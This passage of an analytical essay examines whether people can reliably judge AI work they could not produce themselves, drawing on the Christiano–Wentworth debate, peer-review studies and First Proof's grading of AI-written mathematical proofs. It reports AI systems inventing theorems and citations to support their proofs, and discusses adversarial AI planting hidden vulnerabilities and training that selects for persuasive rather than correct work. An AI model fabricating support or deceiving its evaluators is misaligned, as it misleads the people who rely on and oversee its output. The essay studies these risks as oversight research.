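Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues that most real problems lie outside NP. He says he cannot write a test that only the best refrigerator for him, judged by his own long-term values, would pass. He also describes a product made by 100 workers, each responsible for one part, that fails if any part is faulty. If it fails, a worker may be unable to tell even afterwards whether their own part was good. A commenter objected that P and NP apply only to precisely stated problems, and choosing a refrigerator isn't one. That seems correct, but it doesn't help Christiano much, because the judge still doesn't know what to test, and a faster computer would not solve that.

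### Rejecting whatever is unclear

Christiano's main reply is that a judge doesn't have to rule on every possible submission. Suppose he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If somebody brings one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, he can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring it with very precise instruments. Likewise, if he asks for a program that halts and receives one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic, he can say "try again." A judge who accepts only programs without loops or self-reference would reject many that halt, but could easily tell that the accepted ones do.

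The producer can also make checking easier by supplying a witness, which is extra information that helps others verify the answer. The newsletter Computer Things points out that although the general halting problem is unsolvable, anyone can check a claim that a program halts within a given number of steps by running it for that many steps. This is practical for a thousand steps but infeasible for 10⁴⁶.

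Judges can reject unclear work with little loss when an AI system can produce more. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike says that rarely accepting a bad proposal matters much more than catching every good one, because more computing power can make up for the good ones that judges reject. If judges could follow only one correct proof in ten, a developer could get a usable proof by having the system generate about ten correct ones.

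Sending back unclear work protects judges from their own confusion, but it doesn't raise their ability. A judge who sends back everything unclear will also send back correct work that is too advanced for them. The Riemann hypothesis proof, at 17 million lines, would never have got past a judge who insisted on following every step without a computer. This limit won't matter much if AI systems can nearly always find a version that people can follow. If some results have no such version, people will have to do without them or accept them on other grounds.

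Wentworth objects that asking again works poorly against an adversary, who will search for work that looks clear but contains a flaw. Leike had already named similar exceptions to the rule that checking is easier than producing in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Writing one's own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. An AI system could also plant a hidden vulnerability in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. A reviewer also can't safely run suspicious code to see what it does. Leike thinks rewriting such code from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

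According to Wentworth, reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. He thinks almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. If a reviewer has a 30 percent chance of catching each dishonest submission and the misses are independent, the chance of missing ten in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. But a reviewer who doesn't know about the trick with random numbers will miss it all ten times, and in some settings a single miss could be disastrous.

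Christiano also argues that confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it, so a judge can rely on somebody else to point flaws out. He looked at entries in a contest for programs with hidden malicious behavior and found that laypeople could recognize the attack fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice a flaw that is hard to recognize even when pointed out, so not having seen one is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by carrying out the attack. Methods that have AI systems criticize each other's work in front of a human judge, such as debate, depend on flaws being much easier to confirm than to find. Another commenter noted that a judge can confirm each reported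 bug and still have no good reason to believe that none remain. The complexity class NP has the same asymmetry, since it requires a quick check only for "yes" answers. An input that crashes a program proves that the program has a bug, but there may be no short proof that it has none.

### Easier, easy, and easy for whom

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing the claim that checking is easy with the claim that checking is easier than producing. In the 2024 post, Wentworth writes that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws he hadn't noticed that would have been worth paying to fix. A commenter replied that this is evidence against checking being easy, whereas Christiano claims that checking is easier than producing. Refuting Christiano would require showing that building a better refrigerator from scratch is easier than noticing what is wrong with the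 present one. Christiano had drawn a similar distinction in 2022 between "recognition is not trivial" and "recognition is as hard as generation."

Checking is probably easier than producing for most work that people delegate, but the total time needed to check also matters. A reviewer can finish in two days if a result takes 1,000 hours to produce and 12 to check. Almost nobody will check a result that takes 1,000 years to produce and 12 years to check, even though the ratio is the same. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) observes that better AI lets one person produce many more plausible results, while somebody still has to check each one separately. At Leike's 12 hours per paper, which is probably too low for research mathematics, checking the 700 or so papers that OpenAI released in October would take about 8,400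 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person.

Whether checking is easy in absolute terms depends on the subject. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contrasts "easy" with "shaky" verification. It argues that people can safely use AI to discover proofs because they can confirm the result without knowing how the system found it. By contrast, chemists synthesized thalidomide before biologists could verify its long-term side effects, and the drug caused severe birth defects. One product can also be easy to check in some respects and hard in others. Anyone can tell whether a chair is comfortable, but not whether the chemicals used to make it are harmful. Wentworth thinks a single hard-to-check property is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it, and gives strategic deception by an AI system as an example.

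How hard it is to check work may depend on what the checker already knows. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper about university mathematics, separates bounded checks, which take less effort than producing the work, from unbounded ones, which require full competence in the subject. A student who can recite the definition of a limit but can't use it, for example, may struggle to judge an AI-written argument that depends on it. The paper counts checking research-level argument as unbounded, which probably goes too far for experts, given that Ryu recognized correct steps in a proof he had failed to find. But even an efficient check may take years to learn. Dai guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took about a tenth of the effort people had already spent learning to recognize good ciphers. Christiano still thinks that recognizing a good cipher is clearly easier than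 designing one. Both can be right, because Christiano is comparing the tasks for people who already have the knowledge, and Dai is counting the effort of acquiring it.

Checking is a different problem when the producer wants to be believed. An AI system can pose this problem without intending to deceive, because training on human approval favors whatever wins approval. One participant in the 2022 discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* imagined that 2²⁰⁰ possible alignment proposals look promising to a reviewer and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A system that picked at random from the promising ones would almost never pick a correct one. Christiano answered that the same argument would apply to proposals written by people, which are sometimes right. He thinks fooling a judge is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but that this reverses fairly quickly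 as the evaluation gets longer and informed critics take part. Wentworth doubts that better evaluation helps much until it is nearly perfect, and he agreed with Christiano that this was a central point of disagreement. Leike thinks unaided people would probably accept some bad proposals.

The argument that judges run out can hold even if checking is easier than producing, because people may only be able to check work up to a fixed margin beyond what they can produce, and AI that keeps improving will eventually pass that margin. The argument would fail if everyone could easily check work at every level, even when the producer wants to be believed, but thalidomide and the chair show that they can't. It would also fail if, at each level AI reaches, at least one available person could reliably check the work, even after training has selected it for persuasiveness. The distinction between P and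 NP makes this plausible where the AI system can supply a witness and people know what to test. For other work, it depends on how well people judge what they could not have produced.

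## How well people judge work they could not have produced

Researchers regularly judge work that they could not have produced. A journal editor sends a paper to two or three referees, specialists who read it and recommend whether to publish. If the paper proves a new theorem, some of them may have tried to prove it themselves and failed. If referees reliably catch errors in proofs they could not have found, people could go on judging AI work for some time after they can no longer match it.

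### Understanding a field without working in it

In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two abilities that usually go together. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, such as building a detector or proving a theorem. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work as practitioners do, without being able to do it. People acquire it through years of conversation with practitioners. Collins and Evans think a good deal of peer review depends on interactional expertise, because reviewers often don't work in the exact specialty they are reviewing.

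Collins tested this on himself. He had spent about three decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves, but had never done their physics. In a test that he, Evans and two colleagues published in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions about the field, and Collins and a second physicist answered them separately. Nine other specialists compared the two sets of answers and tried to pick out the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins.

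The test shows that an outsider can learn to talk about a field convincingly, but it is weak evidence that an outsider can judge the field's work. Only one outsider took it, the questions needed no calculation, and nobody asked Collins to find the mistake in a flawed derivation. The result is also worrying because nine experts read answers about their own specialty and none identified the person who could do the work. An AI system that writes fluently could presumably pass the same test without being right about anything new.

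Collins also needed physicists to learn from. If AI did most of a field's work, there would be fewer human contributors to talk to, and it isn't clear that conversation with an AI system would teach the same judgment.

### How a novice chooses between experts

Someone with neither kind of expertise has a harder problem. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a novice who has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe but can't assess their reasons. He thinks the novice can look at how each expert argues, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials each has, whether either has a stake in the answer, and how often each has been right before.

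Most of this evidence is weak. An expert who answers every objection smoothly may just be good at debating. Extra supporters add no evidence if they would have agreed whatever the truth was, as a guru's followers would. Goldman has more hope for track records, because everyone can later check some claims that only experts can assess today. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day, so a novice can find out which astronomers to trust without learning astronomy.

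First Proof's organizers relied on each problem's authors to name qualified referees. This works as long as somebody's expertise is beyond dispute, but a result that no human has produced has no author who could name them.

### How often referees agree

The Royal Society began commissioning written referee reports in the 1830s, and its first two referees promptly disagreed, as Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts. Researchers have since measured this kind of disagreement many times. In 2010 Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel combined 48 studies of journal refereeing, which covered 19,443 manuscripts. The average agreement, measured by a statistic called Cohen's kappa, was 0.17. Kappa compares the observed rate of agreement, *p_o*, with the rate that chance alone would produce, *p_e*:

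$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two referees each recommend half of the papers they see, they will agree 50 percent of the time by chance, and only 58.5 percent of the time with a kappa of 0.17. Larger studies tended to find less agreement than smaller ones, so even 0.17 may be too high. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) cites this work in a long list of known faults in peer review, along with evidence that reviewers miss major errors.

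The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has tested whether two committees make the same decisions on the same submissions. In 2014 its organizers gave 166 submissions to two committees, which disagreed on 43 of them, or 26 percent. In 2021 new organizers repeated the test with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 203, or 23 percent. The 2021 result matches the 77 percent agreement that Leike cites as evidence that reviewing works.

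That figure overstates how well the committees agreed, because some agreement would occur by chance. Each committee accepted only about 23 percent of papers, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree on 65 percent of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.35. If the conference had run the process again, roughly half of the list of accepted papers would have changed.

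### Why agreement is not accuracy

None of these numbers measures how often referees are right, and low agreement is poor evidence that they misjudge correctness. Conference reviewers mostly decide which papers are interesting enough to accept, and reasonable people can disagree about that even if they would all spot the same mistake.

High agreement can be just as uninformative. Suppose each committee is right with probability *a*, and that the two make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement of 77 percent means

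$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.77$$

This equation has two solutions, 0.87 and 0.13, so committees that are right 87 percent of the time agree exactly as often as committees that are right 13 percent of the time. If committees tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is even weaker evidence that they are right. Benedikt Löwe, whom Fukui cites, has likewise pointed out that measuring agreement between mathematics referees cannot show whether the referees judge correctness reliably.

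To measure accuracy, researchers need papers whose errors they already know. In 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues tested 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ by planting nine major errors in each of three papers. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training them in between made little difference.

This poor result probably doesn't reflect the checking margin. The errors were in the design and analysis of medical trials, and many of the reviewers could presumably have run a sound trial themselves. They missed most of the errors in work at or below their own level, perhaps because they read quickly or didn't expect a paper to be that bad. Judges can miss errors they are able to catch, so a high miss rate on difficult work doesn't show that the work was too difficult for them.

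### What referees do in mathematics

Mathematics should be the clearest test, since a proof is either valid or not and a referee can in principle check every step. Some of its best-known cases suggest that mathematicians can judge proofs far beyond what they could produce themselves. In 2002 and 2003, Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional shapes that had been open for about a century, but he never submitted it to a journal. Several teams, none of whose members had managed to prove the conjecture, worked through his three papers, filled in the steps he had left out and wrote long accounts of the argument. Within a few years they had established that his proof was correct.

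Nick Katz, a mathematician at Princeton, did something similar when he refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles announced the proof in June 1993, and the journal divided his manuscript of about 200 pages among six referees. Katz spent the summer on one section and wrote to Wiles whenever he couldn't follow a step. Wiles usually cleared up the matter quickly, but in August Katz asked about a step that Wiles could not explain to his satisfaction, and they realized that part of the argument didn't work. Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor needed about a year to get around the problem, and the finished proof appeared in May 1995.

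Katz could find the gap without knowing how to fix it or how to prove the theorem. He only had to notice that he didn't understand something and keep asking, much as Christiano proposes that a judge should send back whatever is unclear. But this took an outstanding specialist months, with Wiles answering questions throughout. According to Simon Singh's book *Fermat's Last Theorem*, Katz had also sat through Wiles's lectures on this part of the proof a few months earlier, and neither of them had noticed the problem. Fukui points out that the circumstances were unusual, because the best possible experts were reading the most important result in decades.

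Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture but could not check all its computer calculations, which took up three gigabytes and accompanied some 250 pages of text. The conjecture says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The panel reported that it was "99% certain" the proof was right, and the editor told Hales that the referees "have run out of energy to devote to the problem." The journal published the main paper in 2005 anyway, and a formal proof removed the remaining doubt in 2014.

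The Kepler referees probably had enough skill, since they could have understood any one of the calculations, but there were too many to check. So even work that is much easier to check than to produce can be too long for people to check, and AI systems can easily write very long proofs.

Experts can also study a proof closely and reach opposite conclusions. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported in 2018 that one step had a gap that no small change would repair, and Mochizuki rejected their reading. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, after a committee that excluded him approved them. Most mathematicians still don't accept the proof. Everyone outside this small group of specialists is in the position of Goldman's novice, who has to decide which expert to trust without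 being able to judge the argument directly.

Ordinary papers get much less attention. The sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen interviewed editors of leading mathematics journals, and according to Fukui, these editors first ask for quick opinions on whether a paper is important. The detailed reading comes later, is slow, and never guarantees that the paper is correct. Melvyn Nathanson, a number theorist, has written that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his own papers was wrong. He concluded that hardly anyone checks a hard technical argument in detail when they trust its author.

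So the successes show what referees can do when a result is famous enough. AI output is more likely to get the usual refereeing that the editors describe, because there is so much of it.

### First Proof's test in June

First Proof's February round had no formal grading. Moskowitz writes in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organizers found some of the solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness." The final score was also uncertain. Moskowitz reports that AI systems solved at least six of the ten problems, while the mathematician Daniel Litt said "maybe eight" in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The systems also produced thousands of pages of wrong answers, some with a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

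For the June round, the organizers ran the systems themselves. Two or three of the thirty referees read each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees could ask each other to clarify points of mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts. The editors then combined these into a single decision.

Of the four grades, "minor revisions" allowed only errors that were easy to correct. "Major revisions" meant the strategy might work but would take significant effort to fix, and "reject" meant there was no clear way to save the strategy. A correct, comprehensible proof could not be graded below "minor revisions", however badly written.

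The editors' decisions, as Abouzaid and colleagues report them, came out as follows:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

ProofCouncil has only nine decisions because a technical fault kept it from submitting a solution to one problem. If the top two grades count as passes, 17 of the 39 solutions passed.

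The referees seem to have agreed far more often than conference reviewers do. According to the editors' summaries, they split over the grade for only two solutions. They were divided between essentially flawless and minor revisions on one, and between major revisions and rejection on the other, so neither split affected whether the solution passed. But Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes the passing standard as "somewhat murky" and reports that some answers were close to it. Agreement was probably high because the referees were mainly judging correctness, and perhaps also because they worked in the same building and could talk to each other.

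### What the referees caught

Many of the errors involved invented support. Larry Guth of MIT contributed a geometry problem, and ChatGPT's solution relied on a theorem it attributed to one of his earlier papers. The paper contains no such theorem, and the quoted statement was essentially what ChatGPT was supposed to prove. All three referees noticed. Momus, working on a different problem, made up a definition and cited a paper that predated the concept.

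Referees could refute some solutions very quickly. Momus's attempt at Guth's problem relied on two inequalities about the sizes of boxes. A referee pointed out that enlarging the boxes by a factor *c* multiplies one side by *c*⁴ and the other by *c*⁵, so the inequalities can't hold at every size. With checks like this, judging takes much less work than producing, because a referee can rule out an argument without following it.

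Other errors took expertise to find. One problem asked whether a randomly disturbed heat equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behavior. ChatGPT's answer relied on a theorem that it cited as holding everywhere, but the theorem holds only *almost* everywhere, a technical term that allows for exceptions. All three referees rejected the solution, though a slightly less qualified panel might well have passed it. The editors remarked that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

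Referees also noticed that the systems tended to write out routine steps in detail and rush through the hardest ones. A judge therefore has to know which steps are hard in order to check them, since a random sample of the proof will mostly show sound work.

The best evidence that people can judge work well beyond what they could produce comes from correct solutions that surprised the referees. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to solve the heat-equation problem, and one of them wrote that it had taken the right mix of people. ProofCouncil solved it by a different route and proved a stronger intermediate result than theirs. All three referees rated the AI's proof essentially flawless. On a problem about probability, ProofCouncil established an inequality for a family of cases that the referees believed was new. All three accepted the mathematics, though they had no human proof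 of those cases to compare it with.

The panel reached the limit of what it could judge with a solution about matroids, structures that generalize the idea of independence in algebra. ProofCouncil cited two sources for a crucial fact, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a lot of time on the missing step and thought the fact was probably true. They had some ideas for proving it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. They could tell that the argument was incomplete, but not whether its conclusion was right. That is enough for a referee to assess the proof, but not for someone who needs to know whether to rely on the claim.

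Grading the solutions was slower than producing them. Thirty people worked for two days, a total of 60 working days, or about a day and a half per solution. ChatGPT produced its ten solutions for $117, and nine of them took less than six hours in total. One of the flawless proofs was so densely written that a referee called it difficult to check line by line. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that grading AI solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task." According to Moskowitz, Abouzaid considered the difficulty of checking to be one of the main findings.

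### What changed in October

The October round used ten new problems, with human proofs of up to 12 pages, up from eight. About thirty reviewers again met for two days, this time scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately, as First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from −1 to 1, on which a problem counted as solved if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. By that standard, the five systems solved nine, seven, four, three and none of the problems.

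Wrong answers could now score below zero, so a system was better off submitting nothing than a bad proof. Anthropic's entry left some problems unanswered. Withholding bad proofs saves referees' time, but a system can do this only if it can tell when its own proof is bad.

AI had clearly improved since June, and a panel of the same size still reached its verdicts in two days, which is mildly reassuring. However, the writing in the solutions had not improved as much. First Proof reports that about a third of the solutions from ProofCouncil, the best system, received negative average scores for exposition, and that reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of the ten solutions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Referees have to work out whatever a proof leaves unexplained or uncited.

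Every problem in both rounds already had a human solution, which another expert had refereed before the test began. This gave the graders help they wouldn't have with an open problem. For instance, they knew the correct answers to the yes-or-no questions, so they could reject two of the June solutions partly for trying to prove something false. The problems were also within reach of people in the field, who had usually solved them within weeks or months, and the referees came from the same specialties. First Proof therefore shows that specialists can reliably judge AI work at roughly their own level, and sometimes work that takes an unfamiliar route, but it doesn't show how far above that level they can judge.

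### How much a second referee helps

The usual remedy when one referee may miss something is to use several. If each referee misses 30 percent of errors, independently of the others, two referees together miss 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3) and three miss 2.7 percent.

In practice some errors are harder to notice than others, and referees with the same training tend to overlook the same ones. Let *m_e* be the chance that a referee misses a particular error *e*, and *m* the average over all errors. The share that two referees both miss is

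$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m_e)$$

The variance is zero only if every error is equally hard to spot. Suppose instead that 10 percent of errors are invisible to everyone in the specialty. For each referee to still miss 30 percent of all errors, each must miss about 22 percent of the rest. Two referees would then both miss 14.4 percent of all errors instead of 9 percent. Three would all miss 11 percent, and adding more referees could not bring the figure below 10 percent.

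The referees' reports would not reveal the problem either. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An editor could estimate the number of errors this way. If there are 100 errors and each of the two referees independently finds 70, they will have about 49 in common, which gives an estimate of 70 × 70 / 49 = 100. If the shared blind spot hides ten of the errors from both referees but each still finds 70, they will have about 54 in common, and the estimate will fall to 90, leaving out the hidden ten. The greater overlap would also look like better agreement.

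First Proof's referees may have shared blind spots, since each problem's author suggested people from the same narrow field. A referee from a neighboring field might help, but would probably miss more errors overall.

### How to measure the margin

A direct measurement would have to establish whether a judge could have produced a piece of work and whether the judge's verdict on it was right. Researchers could give mathematicians several days to try a set of problems, then have each person grade solutions to the problems they had failed to solve. Some solutions would be correct and others would contain a single serious flaw, which the judge would have to locate so that lucky guesses didn't count. Formal proofs could verify the correct solutions. By repeating this with harder and harder problems, the researchers could find the point at which verdicts stop being reliable, say when accuracy falls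 below 90 percent. The checking margin is the distance between that point and the hardest problems the judge can solve.

This would take a lot of time. First Proof's June referees wrote at least 78 reports in 60 working days, or about three quarters of a day each. At that rate, 100 verdicts at a single level of difficulty would take about 77 working days, and an accuracy of 90 percent would still have a standard error of three percentage points.

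Ranking the problems by difficulty would also be hard. Williams told Castelvecchi, in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that the June problems no system solved tended to be further from anything in the literature than the others, but were not necessarily harder. A judge's margin may likewise be wide for new combinations of familiar methods and narrow for unfamiliar methods.

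Errors that researchers plant, like those in the BMJ papers, may be easier to find than errors that remain in the proofs of an AI system whose training rewards convincing ones. The 22 solutions that failed in June would make better test material, because AI systems wrote them while trying to solve the problems and experts have already identified their flaws. First Proof could also collect some of the missing evidence in its next round, planned for January 2027, by asking referees to spend a few hours on each problem before they see any solutions.

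## When experts reject correct claims that have no precedent

Besides missing errors, experts can reject correct work, and they are probably most likely to do so when a claim has no precedent. They rarely have time to check a surprising claim in full, so they rely partly on how well it fits what their field already believes. If an AI system produces correct results that contradict those beliefs, experts may reject its most original work first.

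### What the critics knew

Nobel laureates have often described in lectures and memoirs how experts resisted their discoveries. *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) collects their accounts, and in several of them the critics had good reasons to object.

In the late 1960s Baruch Blumberg linked a protein in blood, which he called the Australia antigen, to viral hepatitis. Referees at first rejected one of his papers because it proposed another "candidate virus" when there were already many. Earlier announcements of the cause of hepatitis had been wrong, so a new one was likely to be wrong too. Within a few years other laboratories had confirmed the link and seen the virus under electron microscopes.

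Around 1980, every known enzyme was a protein. Thomas Cech then found that RNA from a single-celled organism could cut out a piece of itself and join up the ends without any protein. When he and Brenda Bass sent a paper on this RNA to Nature, all three referees strongly criticized words such as "catalysis." They had a point, because a catalyst by definition comes out of a reaction unchanged, and this RNA altered itself. The objection weakened between 1983 and 1986, when experiments showed that other RNA molecules could act on their targets repeatedly.

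In 1972 David Lee, Douglas Osheroff and Robert Richardson reported strange magnetic behavior in liquid helium-3, just above absolute zero. It was the first sign that this liquid can flow without friction. A referee for Physical Review Letters argued that the system "cannot do what the authors are suggesting it does." The three had given critics some reason for doubt, since earlier that year they had attributed the same effect to solid helium. They argued at length with the editor, who eventually published the paper.

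Many of the other rejections had little to do with whether the claim was true. A biochemistry journal found Arne Tiselius's work on separating proteins too "physical." Nature told Hans Krebs it already had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks. A referee thought the first report on the scanning tunneling microscope was "not interesting enough." These journals and referees misjudged the work's importance or had no room for it, so their mistakes are weak evidence about how well experts recognize a correct argument.

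### How often it happens

In a 1961 article in Science, the sociologist Bernard Barber argued that historians had written a good deal about religious and political resistance to discoveries but much less about resistance from scientists themselves. He traced this resistance to scientists' existing theories, their preferred methods, rivalry between schools of thought and the discoverer's standing. In one of his examples, a committee rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that was missing his name, then found merit in it after learning he wrote it. Barber gave examples of resistance but didn't estimate how common it was.

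Campanario counted 19 Nobel laureates who met resistance from other scientists and 24 who had trouble with editors or referees. Thomson Reuters' *Identifying Nobel Laureates* (2009) counts 537 laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine up to that year, so the 24 are about 4.5 percent. The true share must be higher, because Campanario could count only laureates who had left an account. In an earlier survey, *Rejecting highly cited papers* (2007), Campanario and Acedo wrote to 815 researchers who had written highly cited articles. Of the 132 who replied, 85 (64 percent) reported trouble with referees, editors or other scientists. Those 85 are only 10 percent of everyone asked, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

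There is also evidence that leading journals often welcome such work. Luiggi's *The Nobel Curse* describes a study of 204 laureates from 1980 to 2009. Their first papers on the prizewinning idea tended to appear in more prestigious journals than the papers they wrote after winning.

Lists of vindicated outsiders suffer from survivorship bias. They show that experts sometimes reject correct claims, but not how often a rejected claim is correct, because they leave out the wrong claims that the same experts rejected and the correct claims that nobody ever revived. Max Planck's own case doesn't fit his famous complaint that a new truth wins only when its opponents die. An essay in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) points out that physicists soon took quantum theory seriously because a surprising experimental result required it.

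A fairer test starts with every submission, good or bad. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Of these, 808 were eventually published in some journal. The three journals had rejected the 14 papers that went on to be cited most, 12 of them without consulting referees, a practice called desk rejection.

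This looks damning, but the journals accepted only 62 of the manuscripts, according to Physics Today. If they had picked 62 of the 808 papers by lottery, the chance of missing all of the top 14 would have been about

$$\left(1 - \frac{62}{808}\right)^{14} \approx 0.33$$

So the result is weak evidence of a bias against exceptional papers, though it does suggest that the editors' judgment was of little help in finding them. Their judgment was better on average. Accepted papers drew more citations than rejected ones, and among the rejected papers, those sent to referees drew more than those rejected without review. Citations also measure attention rather than correctness, and a medical journal may sensibly reject a popular laboratory method that its readers, mostly doctors, will never use.

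Mistaken desk rejections are still a worry, even though *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* argues that editors use desk rejection mainly on the weakest papers and on those outside a journal's scope. Editors can desk-reject a paper after reading little of it, and Nikolic points out in *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* that the decisions that leave editors the most discretion are also the hardest for anyone else to check.

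Larger studies also find that reviewers can predict success, though not very well. In *What does peer review know?*, Clancy describes one study of more than 100,000 research projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Among funded proposals, those with the best scores were about twice as likely as those at the 10th percentile to lead to a paper in the most-cited 0.1%. Clancy would have expected them to be closer to ten times as likely if reviewers were really accurate.

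### Whether novelty itself lowers the score

None of these studies separates originality from other reasons for rejection. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tried to do so in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers at the school, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

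Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers. A librarian had assigned the keywords from a standard medical vocabulary. They ranked the proposals by novelty and estimated how scores changed with rank, adjusting for the evaluator, the topic, the author's publication record and features such as length. They estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.64), a gap about as large as the standard deviation of all the scores (2.6).

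The penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among more conventional ones, a little more novelty raised the score. The estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because the researchers had the authors' records only for proposals from their own university. An unusual pair of keywords is also a crude sign of an original idea.

Evaluators whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more problems. They found no sign that the penalty for novelty depended on how close the evaluator's work was to the proposal. If that is right, replacing specialists with researchers from neighboring fields would raise scores overall but leave novel work at the same disadvantage. Averaging more opinions wouldn't help either, because evaluators tend to err in the same direction.

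Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average, in which case the low scores were fair. Their evaluators were also predicting the impact of research that nobody had done yet. Novelty may matter less when experts judge whether a finished argument is correct.

Specialists may recognize that a novel result is correct and still underrate it. A World Economic Forum (2016) article describes research that found novel work has its main impact outside its own field, where the usual referees don't work.

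### Why caution usually pays

Critics of surprising claims have a good defense, because most such claims are wrong. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, tested this defense in 2026 when he sent a number theory journal a long paper about magic squares, in which every row, column and main diagonal has the same sum. The paper claimed to prove that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers, a question that remains open.

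The reviewer declined the paper without looking for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this result almost always contain a subtle mistake, that few number theorists would agree to search for it, and that this paper was very unlikely to be an exception. The reviewer said that if Fukui truly believed the argument, he should write it in Lean with AI coding agents and make the formal proof public.

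Fukui had never written any Lean, but he spent the next few months doing this. Lean accepted large parts of the argument. The last step required that certain expressions never equal a square number, but the manuscript had argued only that they were not squares of polynomials, which is a weaker claim. For example, *t*² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but it equals 1, a square number, when *t* is 0. To get the step into Lean, Fukui had to state the missing claim as a separate assumption, and then he could see that his sixty pages contained no proof of it.

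Fukui calls the reviewer's verdict "a forecast," not "a finding." The reviewer based it on the record of earlier attempts and would presumably have written the same note about a correct proof. Blumberg's referees had reasoned the same way about candidate viruses, and they were wrong. Whether experts should rely on such forecasts depends on how many of the claims they receive are correct.

Suppose experts accept 60 percent of correct claims and 5 percent of wrong ones. These invented rates describe cautious, fairly good judges. The table shows how they would judge 1,000 claims as the number of correct ones rises.

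| Correct claims | Correct claims rejected | Wrong claims rejected | Share of rejections that are mistaken | Share of acceptances that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 940.5 | 0.4% | 11% |
| 100 | 40 | 855 | 4.5% | 57% |
| 500 | 200 | 475 | 30% | 92% |
| 900 | 360 | 95 | 79% | 99% |

When 1 percent of 1,000 claims are correct, fewer than one rejection in 200 is a mistake. The experts are too lenient in this case, since they accept about 50 wrong claims along with 6 correct ones. When half the claims are correct, the same experts reject 200 correct results, and almost a third of their rejections are mistakes. Their ability and standards are the same in both cases, but in the second a more capable AI system has sent them better work.

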